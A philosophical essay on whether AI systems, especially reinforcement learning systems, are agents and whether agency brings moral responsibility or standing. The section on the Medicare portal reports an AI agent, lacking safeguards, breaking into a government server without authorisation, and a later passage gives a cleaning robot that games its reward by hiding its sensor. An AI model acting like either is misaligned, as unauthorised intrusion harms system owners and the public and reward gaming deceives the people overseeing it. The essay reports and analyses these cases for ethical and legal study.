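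Minimal agency also probably does not require an agent to act without an outside prompt. A spider that runs when a fly shakes its web is responding to the fly, but the running is still something the spider does. List makes a similar point about AI systems that do nothing until somebody gives them a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm would not treat such systems as acting on their own, because people initiate and supervise what they do. List replies that a system can be an agent while it works on the task and inactive the rest of the time, much like an animal that hibernates.

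## Does being an agent bring moral responsibility or moral standing?

A dog that waits until the kitchen is empty and then takes a chicken off the counter has done something. Its owner may shout at it and will keep the next chicken out of reach, but she doesn't think the dog owes her an apology. She also thinks it would be wrong to kick the dog, because of what the kick would do to it. The dog is therefore an agent without moral responsibility, since it can't owe anything to others. But it has moral standing, which means that others owe it treatment that counts its interests for their own sake. Being an agent might bring responsibility, standing, both or neither.

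### What responsibility adds to agency

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the control that responsibility requires. In their view, a person has this control over an act if the process that produces it is her own and responds to reasons. She must be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. The process must also be able to lead her to act differently if she has good enough reason.

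Suppose a shop assistant takes a twenty-pound note from the till. He understands that the money belongs to someone else but ignores that reason to leave it, and he would have left it if a camera had been pointing at him. He has the control required for moral responsibility. He would lack that control if he had a compulsion to take the note so strong that no reason could stop him.

The dog passes part of this test, since it would have left the chicken alone if its owner had been in the room. But it can respond to only a few reasons, and it can't respond to the fact that the chicken was for somebody else's dinner. A two-year-old who bites her brother comes closer to passing. She may stop when he cries, but she can't yet understand why his pain is a reason not to bite him even when nobody is there to tell her off.

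Fischer and Ravizza designed their account so that a person could be responsible even if determinism were true and she could not have acted otherwise. On such a view, dogs are exempt from blame because of what they can't understand, whether or not they could have acted otherwise.

Responsibility also requires some grasp of what one is doing. A nurse who injects a patient from a bottle that someone else mislabelled controls her hands, but we don't blame her for the result unless she should have noticed the mistake. A toddler who drops a phone into the toilet to hear the splash knows she is dropping it, but not that she is destroying something her father needs. Many philosophers think the person must also grasp why the act matters. They disagree about psychopaths, some of whom can say that cruelty is wrong but seem to regard this as a local rule, like a dress code.

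The last requirement is being able to answer for what one did. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The liar can defend the lie, or admit that it was wrong and take it back, because the lie expressed a commitment of his, though a bad one, and the seizure did not. Dogs may cower when their owners shout, but they can't explain themselves or take anything back. It is less clear whether answering for an act also requires caring about one's own motives. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care about his, but if he robbed a pharmacy, he could still tell the police why he did it.

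The minimal definition of agency includes none of these requirements. The bird that pecks at red pellets is sensitive to how things are, but to be an agent it doesn't need to weigh considerations, know why anything matters to anyone else, or be able to give reasons for pecking.

### Machines that cause harm

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders drew a similar distinction for machines. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside cause, and can change the rules by which it does so. They call it a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm. Such a system is accountable for a harm if it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also has the mental states that make praise or blame appropriate. Even if a system is accountable but not responsible, engineers can repair, disconnect or delete it, much as an owner might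 retrain a dog that bites or keep it away from children.

"Accountable" is an unfortunate word for these machines, because we usually call people accountable when they have to explain themselves, which the machines can't do. But the distinction between accountability and blame is useful. If a trading program loses a pension fund's money, the fund needs to know which program made the trades and how to stop it. The fund can find this out without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

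The philosopher Deborah Johnson denies that machines are moral agents. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* sets out the view she developed with Merel Noorman, which allows machines two weaker kinds of agency. Some machines contribute to results together with the people who use them. Others act on someone's behalf, as an online trading system does the work of a stockbroker. Johnson argues that in both cases the machine's behaviour remains tied to the intentions of its designers and users. A traffic light and a police officer may direct traffic equally well, but they differ morally. An officer who waves a lorry into the path of a bus has to explain herself, whereas if the light fails, we question whoever maintains it.

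Carissa Véliz reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. She compares algorithms to imaginary zombies that behave like people but have no experiences, and argues that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure can't understand what it means to hurt someone. Her argument is about understanding why an act matters, so it leaves open whether a machine without feelings could be a simpler kind of agent.

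Johnson's argument depends more on how closely machines follow their designers' intentions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. Programs that learn often do things that nobody intended or foresaw. This weakens Johnson's claim that human intentions determine a machine's behaviour, but it doesn't make the machine responsible. We don't blame a toddler for behaviour that its parents failed to control.

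Johnson and Noorman also distinguish two senses of "autonomous". An autonomous system in the engineering sense operates without human control, while an autonomous being in the moral sense freely chooses how to act and is the author of its actions. They reserve moral autonomy for human beings and warn that confusing the two senses could lead people to treat machines as responsible.

Tollon accepts the warning but would rather drop the word. He objects to the engineering sense because people prepare a system, start it, retrieve it when something goes wrong, fix it and restart it. If the system works well, its success is largely a joint achievement of people and machine, so there is no clear point at which its independence begins. But a system can operate independently for a while even if people made that possible, just as a sailor who returns to port for repairs has still sailed alone between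 visits.

His objection to the moral sense is stronger. Johnson traces human responsibility to something non-deterministic in human decisions, which commits her to a disputed theory of free will. Johnson doesn't need that theory to distinguish the officer from the traffic light. The officer can recognise a reason to stop the traffic that nobody prepared her for, such as a child chasing a ball, and can explain afterwards why she stopped it.

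### Sampling and choosing

Language models make the question harder because they can produce explanations and apologies. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague for theft, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. A rule that always picks the most probable token will produce "yes" every time, while sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, will produce "no" about three times in ten.

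In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness makes an answer uncertain without giving it an author. This is part of a longer argument:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires original meaning, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
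3. Agency of this sort is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither original meaning nor the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Language models are therefore not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

Promising illustrates the second step. Someone who promises to return a book understands that she has committed herself to doing it. She can later recognise whether she kept her promise, and own up if she broke it. Keshet thinks that a system whose meanings come only from its users has no standpoint from which to make a commitment or notice that it has broken one.

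Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next token in human writing, not for truth or understanding. A model trained only on text relates words to other words, not to the things they stand for. Models that also process images or sound are better placed to connect words to things, but Keshet cites evidence that they often rely on the text and neglect the other inputs. Some models write out intermediate steps or produce several solutions and select the most common one. He regards this too as statistical selection, because the model doesn't recognise the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects.

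Sampling matters less than the title suggests. A model that always produces the most probable token doesn't sample, and Keshet would deny it responsibility just as firmly. If a model contributes anything of its own, it does so when it computes the probabilities, before the random draw. So whether a model samples doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

The point about training is also inconclusive. The bird's food reward wasn't defined in terms of understanding either, but on Dretske's account the bird's visual state still acquired a meaning. Whether a language model's states have acquired meaning in a similar way depends on what they represent and how they affect its output, and we can't determine that from the training objective alone.

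Keshet considers the objection that free will needs only the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe. He replies that models follow statistical correlations and don't evaluate reasons. But a system may do both. Suppose a model recommends penicillin for an infection, and recommends something else when the user adds that the patient is allergic to it. The allergy is a reason to change the recommendation, and the model changed it because of the allergy. Keshet can say that the model doesn't recognise the allergy as a reason, but then his argument depends on that claim, and the model's reliance on correlations doesn't show that the claim is true.

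His example about promises is more persuasive. A model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. People are inconsistent too, but someone who has publicly defended keeping promises has a standard to live up to, and her friends can hold her to it. If a user showed the model both claims, it might reconcile them well, but that would not prove it had been committed to either.

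Of Keshet's requirements, only original meaning bears on minimal agency. If language models have no meanings except those their users give them, they fail both the minimal definition and the test for responsibility. The ability to take actions as one's own is a much stronger requirement, which the bird doesn't meet. Keshet's argument supports only the conclusion that models that fail his test aren't responsible agents, though he sometimes writes as if they aren't agents at all, for instance when he says that none of the objections establishes "genuine agency".

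### Does agency imply responsibility?

Some philosophers would resist separating agency from moral responsibility, including those who reserve full agency for beings that can earn credit or blame. Robert Sparrow, in a 2007 article on military robots that Tollon quotes, wrote that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". If a robot's decision to attack really was its own, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, who could neither control nor predict it. That leaves only the robot to blame, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a robot. Sparrow stays neutral on whether machines could ever be fully autonomous. But a philosopher who was sure that a machine can't be blameworthy could conclude that its acts were never really its own.

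Tollon answers with the case of a military drone. Someone programs a target into it before take-off, and the drone flies there and carries out the strike by itself. The target turns out to be full of civilians. The drone was autonomous during the flight, but we blame the people who chose the target.

The example isn't ideal, because a person made the fatal mistake before the drone did anything on its own, whereas Sparrow is worried about weapons that choose their own targets. The dog is a better counterexample, because nobody steered it towards the chicken and it is still not to blame. One could reply that dogs aren't autonomous in the sense that matters, but the claim is then about a richer kind of autonomy and no longer gives us a reason to deny that dogs or machines act.

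Another, more practical reason to avoid calling machines agents is that companies might use the word to shift blame onto them. Critics such as Daniel Leufer call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and run these systems. Chan and colleagues agree that people must remain accountable but think that denying agency is the wrong way to ensure it. They call a system more agentic the less its operators need to specify how it should reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and the further ahead it plans. For example, someone who uses a search engine to review the literature has to choose the queries, open the papers and write the summary, while a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the subject.

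They argue that none of these features moves moral responsibility from people to the system. Employers can be liable for negligent hiring when their employees cause harm, even though the employees are agents too, so one party can answer for what another does. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can usually share the blame and a program can't, so more of it falls on the people in charge of the program. They also mention a survey about fictional robots in which respondents mostly placed moral responsibility on the developers.

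Chan and colleagues add that refusing to recognise agency in machines has its own danger. People who are certain that no program could be an agent may not notice how much control they have handed over to one. This seems right, but only a rule about who is accountable can stop a company from blaming the agent.

### Who answers in law

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided such a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay. It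 didn't need to determine how independently the chatbot had operated.

California has made a similar rule by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, among other defences, so the statute doesn't make companies liable for everything their systems do. Nor does it deny that a system can be autonomous.

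Neither rule treats the machine as a party that could be at fault. Both concern compensation, where the law can often make one party pay for what another did. Criminal law is harder to apply, because many crimes require intent or knowledge.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands, without a password, on the server of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by sending them through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program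 files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI's security team found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month, he said that the agent had gained unauthorised access, but he took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI said in a statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

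On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He promised the company would immediately tell those affected by any future breach and monitor new models more closely during training.

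Everyone involved could say that the agent broke into the portal and that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI was also responsible for its staff's decisions about what the agent could reach on the internet and which safeguards to leave out. It was responsible, too, for the four-week delay between documenting the breach and reporting it, in which the agent had no part.

It was much less clear whether anybody had committed a crime. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody foresaw or told it to do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University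 of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute the company anyway, since it could have prevented the attack simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

This looks like one of the gaps that worried Sparrow, because the agent carried out the break-in but can't be guilty, and the company may not have had the guilty state of mind. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a suggested offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.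 A prosecutor could then hold the company at fault for its own carelessness, without having to find criminal intent in the model or claim that the company had intended the break-in. The government also plans to make companies report such incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, because they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

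### Moral standing without feeling

We might have moral obligations to an agent even if it can't have any itself. Dogs and newborn babies have moral standing without being morally responsible for anything, so a machine's lack of moral responsibility doesn't show that we may treat it however we like. It is harder to determine whether a being that acts but feels nothing has interests that we could harm.

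Peter Singer argues that being an agent doesn't bring moral standing, because the capacity to suffer or enjoy things is a precondition for having any interests. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't wrong it, since nothing he does could affect its welfare. A mouse does have an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer. On this view, an agent without feelings is like the stone, however intelligent it is, and failing to reach its goal isn't bad for it.

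The opposing argument starts from the idea that a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants. Suppose a woman wants a faithful husband, but hers cheats on her for thirty years and she never suspects it. Many people would say that this harmed her even though she never felt any worse for it. If a thwarted desire can harm someone who doesn't feel the harm, then perhaps a being with real desires could be harmed without feeling anything. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have used similar reasoning to argue that some AI agents may have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* is more cautious, and treats sufficiently robust agency as one possible basis for moral standing.

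The example of the deceived wife supports less than this, because she can feel. It suggests that a person can be harmed without feeling it, but perhaps nothing could matter to her if she had never felt anything. David Chalmers tests this with imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but have no pleasure, pain or emotion. A Vulcan might still want to finish a mathematical proof, and killing one for our own convenience seems plainly wrong. If so, pleasure and suffering aren't necessary for moral standing. But Chalmers thinks Vulcans have moral standing because they are conscious, so the example doesn't support moral standing for an agent with no experiences at all.

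Even if having desires is enough for moral standing, minimal agency probably isn't. A bacterium may swim towards sugar because of what its chemical state indicates, but it is implausible that it wants the sugar in the way that the woman wanted a faithful husband. Some philosophers would give the bacterium moral standing on other grounds. Paul Taylor held that every living thing has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage whether or not it feels anything. This resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' view that an agent has something at stake in what it does. On Taylor's view, boiling pond water harms many beings with moral standing, so he needed further principles to explain when such harm is permissible. He based moral standing on being alive, not on being able to act, so his argument doesn't give a machine standing merely because it is an agent.

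## Are systems trained by reinforcement learning agents?

A machine could act without deserving blame or having interests that we could harm, but we still need to know which machines act. Computer scientists routinely call reinforcement learning systems "agents", and according to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, reinforcement learning is the part of AI most concerned with building agents. People rarely call a spam filter an agent, although it learns too. Butlin argues that people are right in both cases, and that the difference between the two kinds of learning shows what is missing from Dretske's theory of agency.

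### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

In supervised learning, someone supplies a training set of examples with the right answers, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, where each $y_j = f(x_j)$ for an unknown function $f$. The program has to find a function $h$ that approximates $f$. For a spam filter, each $x$ is an email and each $y$ is "spam" or "not spam". The program's answer for one email doesn't affect which email it receives next.

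In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards rather than from being given the right answers. The program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces an output, called an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a new state that depends on the old state, the action and sometimes chance. The program's way of choosing actions is its policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Similarly, a beginner who learned chess only by playing and finding out whether she had won or lost would have to work out which of her many moves had mattered, and each move would change the positions she faced afterwards.

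### AlexNet and the bird

Butlin's main example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It is now mostly of historical interest, but it is simple and helped establish the methods behind today's systems. For each training picture, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control how strongly its units affect one another, to make the correct answer more likely.

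AlexNet appears to meet Dretske's conditions, which require a system to learn to respond to an internal state partly because of what that state is correlated with. Suppose one pattern of activity in the network usually occurs when the picture shows a panda. Training connects this pattern to the answer "panda", and would not have done so if the pattern had occurred just as often with pictures of teapots. The bird learned to peck at red pellets for a similar reason. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider such programs agents, because they only predict and categorise.

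A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent, and the intuition that it isn't one would not by itself refute the theory. But Butlin identifies a difference that could explain the intuition. AlexNet's answer for one picture doesn't affect the next picture, whereas the bird's peck removes a pellet and so changes the bird's situation.

### How a later reward changes an earlier choice

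Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a program that reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. DQN received the pixels on the screen as input and changes in the score as reward, and it could take the same actions as a human player. It learned each game separately and lost the ability to play one when engineers trained it on another.

The immediate score is a poor guide to how to play. Moving into position for a shot may earn nothing, but the shot can't succeed without it. DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. This value is the total reward that the program can expect from then on. After each action, the program calculates an error:

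$$\text{error} = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The term with $\max$ is the estimated value of the best action in that state, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The program then multiplies the error by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate.

We can add numbers to an example from Butlin. In state $s_1$, action $a_3$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Action $a_2$ gives no reward but leads to state $s_2$, where the only action, $a_4$, gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every value starts at 0.

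The first time the program takes $a_2$, it receives no reward and the value of $a_2$ stays at 0. It then takes $a_4$ and receives a reward of 10, so the error is 10 and the value of $a_4$ rises to 5. The next time it takes $a_2$, it still receives no reward, but it reaches a state whose best action now has a value of 5. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the value of $a_2$ rises to 2.25.

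| Times through $a_2$ and $a_4$ | Value of $a_2$ | Value of $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the long run | 9 | 10 |

The value of $a_3$ can never exceed 1, because it gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it. A program that chooses the action with the highest value will therefore choose $a_2$ from the second time on. It does so because of what follows $a_2$, although $a_2$ itself has never given any reward. Something must make the program try $a_2$ the first time, such as a rule that makes it occasionally choose at random.

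### Outputs that lead to later success

Behaviour is instrumental if a system produces it because it contributes to later success. Butlin builds this into his account of minimal agency, on which a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and it came to respond in this way through a process that involves learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

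AlexNet fails the second condition. Even if answering "panda" always brought up an easier picture next, its training procedure would only compare each answer with the correct label, so AlexNet could never learn to answer "panda" to get the easier picture.

The learning itself has to be sensitive to later success. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze makes each turn because that turn leads towards the exit, but the robot has learned nothing. Butlin also excludes a program that calculates the best policy from a complete model of its environment supplied by a programmer, because such a program has little independence from the programmer.

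He generally excludes programs for "multi-armed bandit" problems too. These programs have to find the best of several slot machines by trying them, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. This exclusion is harder to accept. A creature that could learn only from immediate rewards would be excluded for the same reason, yet it could learn to peck at red pellets, because the food comes straight after the peck. Its pecks would get it food, and it would make them because similar pecks had done so before. Learning that one step leads to another is an important advance, but agency may begin earlier.

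Butlin's hardest case is a copy of a trained reinforcement learner. Suppose we record what the original does in every state and use these records as the labels for supervised learning. The copy will take $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $a_4$ in $s_2$, as the original does. Butlin accepts that in a sense the copy takes $a_2$ for its instrumental value, because this value explains why the original takes it. But he denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning responded only to the labels. The case resembles Swampbird's, except that the copy's behaviour is not an accident. The copy takes $a_2$ because $a_2$ leads to a reward of 10, although it was the original that learned this.

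### Functions and goals

Butlin connects his account with the idea that a history can create norms, or standards of success. Natural selection, for example, gave the heart its function by preserving hearts that pumped blood. Learning also preserves features of a system because of their effects, but that alone isn't enough to give a feature a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in thinking that learning from feedback does create functions because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain results.

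By this standard, the part of AlexNet that detects pandas has a function, but neither AlexNet nor the heart has a goal. Butlin thinks goals belong to whole systems and require a more specific history, in which the system uses information about what its outputs lead to and changes in ways that tend to bring more reward over an episode. A heart can beat badly, but it hasn't learned how to beat from the later effects of its beating. If a system has a goal, we can judge each action by its contribution to that goal. For the trained program in the example, taking $a_3$ would be a mistake even though it gives an immediate reward of 1.

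Butlin intends his accounts of goals and of agency to be equivalent, so neither can serve as independent evidence for the other. He suggests testing the proposal on biological cases. Its classifying most animals as agents, but not most other organisms, populations or parts of organisms, would be some evidence in its favour. It would exclude a bacterium that inherits its method of finding sugar, and anyone who counts bacteria as agents will see that as evidence against it.

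The Bellman equation is too easy to satisfy to replace the history as a test. It says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. The values in the example satisfy it when learning is complete. For $a_2$, this gives $9 = 0 + 0.9 \times 10$. But *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) warns that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation. For example, a stone satisfies it if we assign the stone a reward of zero whatever happens and a value of zero to everything it does.

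### Looking ahead and acting for reasons

Q-learning records only how good an action is, not where it leads. In "model-based" methods, the program learns a model of what follows each action and uses it to choose. R-Max, for example, keeps tables of expected states and rewards, and examines every possible sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead. In our example, such a program would calculate a value of 9 for $a_2$ and 1 for $a_3$. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents, since both learn to choose actions for their later results.

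The two kinds behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose that $a_4$ stops producing a reward after long training. As soon as a model-based program records the change, it can calculate that $a_2$ no longer leads to a reward and switch to $a_3$. The Q-learner has to take $a_2$ six more times before it switches, as the value of $a_2$ falls from 9 to 6.75, 4.5, 2.81, 1.69 and finally 0.98, just below the value of $a_3$. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes this as the difference between goal-directed and habitual control. Psychologists look for the same difference in animals by reducing the value of an outcome and seeing whether an animal still works for it.

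In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search ahead with a model can act for reasons. As Dung describes the argument, these systems represent "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals, and act on those facts. In the example, the fact that $s_2$ offers a reward of 10 counts in favour of $a_2$, and a model-based program takes $a_2$ because it represents that fact.

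Dung objects that this is only goal-directed control. Our brains may calculate the outcomes of small movements in ways we can't experience or reflect on, and it would be odd to call the results our reasons. He thinks a reason must be, or be represented by, a mental state that belongs to the system as a whole, such as a belief the system can combine with different goals and revise when it gets new evidence. Some model-based systems may have such beliefs. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require the ability to recognise one's reasons as reasons and to approve or reject them, but he leaves open whether this is necessary.

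Requiring reflection seems too strong, because Frankfurt's wanton, who never assesses his motives, still has a reason to wait until the dealer is alone. Dung's point about ownership is better, but it is unclear how it applies to a program that consists of little more than a model and a search. Such a program has no larger mind separate from the search, whereas a person is separate from the calculations that guide her hand. A sceptic could conclude either that the program has no hidden reasons or that its reasons belong to nobody.

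Others disagree about whether searching ahead is necessary for agency itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. This seems to exclude DQN, although DQN does estimate the reward that would follow from actions it doesn't take. Dung sets a much lower minimum. He holds that a system has goals if attributing them to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. For him, a chess program can qualify, and a learned sensitivity to instrumental value is only the simplest form of planning.

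### Is the agent the policy or the whole learning process?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right, but the floor is icy and one time in four it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of reaching the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the ice instead made it slip the wrong way three times in four, a mouse that had learned this would try to go left, because it would then usually slide right.

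A thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But engineers who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

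Butlin agrees with Kenton and colleagues that a simple system's history explains much of its apparent pursuit of goals. But Butlin attributes agency to the trained system, while Kenton and colleagues attribute it to a larger system that includes the training. The disagreement may partly reflect a choice of boundary, which would fit Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference. Still, Butlin's choice fits better with how we talk about particular acts. If a robot knocks over a vase a year after its training ended, we would say that the robot knocked it over, not the training process. Kenton and colleagues' definition in *Discovering Agents* is more useful for predicting what would happen if engineers changed the environment and trained the robot again.

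The post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* recommends the neutral word "policy" for a network trained by reinforcement learning (RL) until there is evidence about how that network works. Researchers called RL policies agents as early as 1995, before anyone could have examined whether modern networks plan or pursue goals. A later review of the post agrees that a policy need not be an agent, but argues that the algorithm and its training have a much stronger claim to being one, because together they can learn about an environment, produce a policy as a plan, and carry it out.

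One commenter on the post adds that a policy is only a mathematical function, so only the system that runs it could be an agent. Butlin avoids this problem by applying his account to running systems, not to algorithms. Another commenter argues that reinforcement learning does tend to produce instrumental behaviour, because rewards are often too rare for a system to succeed without it.

### Does agency end when the weights are frozen?

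Engineers often stop training once a system performs well enough, and then use it with its weights fixed, or "frozen". If agents must be able to learn, freezing ends the system's agency. A frozen system would also fail Kagan and colleagues' requirement that an agent's rules keep changing through its own activity. Butlin sees the appeal of such a view but rejects it. He thinks an output is an action if the right kind of learning explains it, and freezing the weights doesn't change that explanation. On his account, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of its behaviour, and it remains one afterwards.

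The timing of reward in training supports his view. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the slides for a 2026 talk, Butlin points out that when a simple network learns without a model, the reward comes only after the network has processed its input. The reward changes the weights but not the processing that has already happened. So if an engineer froze DQN's weights between two moves, the next move would be exactly the same as without the freeze. It would be strange if the freeze meant that move was no longer an action.

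Freezing a Q-learner does remove its ability to correct mistakes. Suppose we swap the results of the two actions in $s_1$, so that $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while $a_3$ leads to $s_2$ and the reward of 10. The frozen Q-learner will keep taking $a_2$ forever. If it were still learning and sometimes tried other actions, it would find that $a_3$ was now better. A man who could no longer form lasting memories might likewise keep walking to a shop that had closed, but the walk would still be something he did. Unlike the frozen Q-learner, he could notice the closed door and go somewhere else.

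Some systems can make adjustments of this kind even when their weights are frozen. A network trained by a method called algorithm distillation can connect rewards with earlier observations and actions, which affects what it does next. Training on many tasks can also teach a system to learn new ones from a few examples, as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* reports of a system called AdA. If such a system adapted when its actions began to have different effects, it would meet Kenton and colleagues' definition on its own.

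Whether DQN meets the minimal definition of agency is less clear. During training, its current weights help determine its next ones, so it has self-influence. After training, the answer depends on what we count as its state. If we include the weights, they keep their values, like the bit in a latch. If we treat them as fixed machinery, a network that computes each action from the current screen alone has no self-influence, and it can affect its own future only by changing what appears on the screen.

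A system with a fixed policy can get worse at its task until someone retrains it, whether or not the system is an agent. For this reason, *Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning should continue after a system goes into use. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) likewise criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. On that view, engineers choose to stop at a fixed policy, and learning would not naturally end there.

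### Can a goal set by a designer be the system's own?

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, whereas humans and other natural agents can change their final goals as well as their plans. The designers of DQN chose the game score as its reward, so one might think that the goal of a high score is theirs.

A learned goal can differ from what the designer wanted. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to keep a floor clean and rewards it whenever its dust sensor gives a low reading. The robot learns to park with the sensor against a clean patch of wall. On Butlin's account, the robot's goal is whatever its learning worked to promote. In this case that is low readings, which the engineer never wanted for their own sake. For Dung, a high level of autonomy includes the ability to develop goals that a designer didn't intentionally provide.

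The engineer still chose the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that this matters for blame. Suppose an agent's reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, favours cheese over grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it was wrong about which action led to cheese. But if it understands the results of its actions and makes no errors, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to value grapes more than cheese, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement. Adding a second reward function to select the first would raise the same problem about the second, and random choices would only make the agent less predictable.

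Sripada concludes that reinforcement learning agents can't truly be morally responsible for what they do, and that we can't be either if we are such agents. Sripada argues that innate likings guide even human goals that seem more flexible. For example, when a boy comes to care about the Detroit Lions by watching football with his father, an innate liking for companionship and athletic skill guides his attachment.

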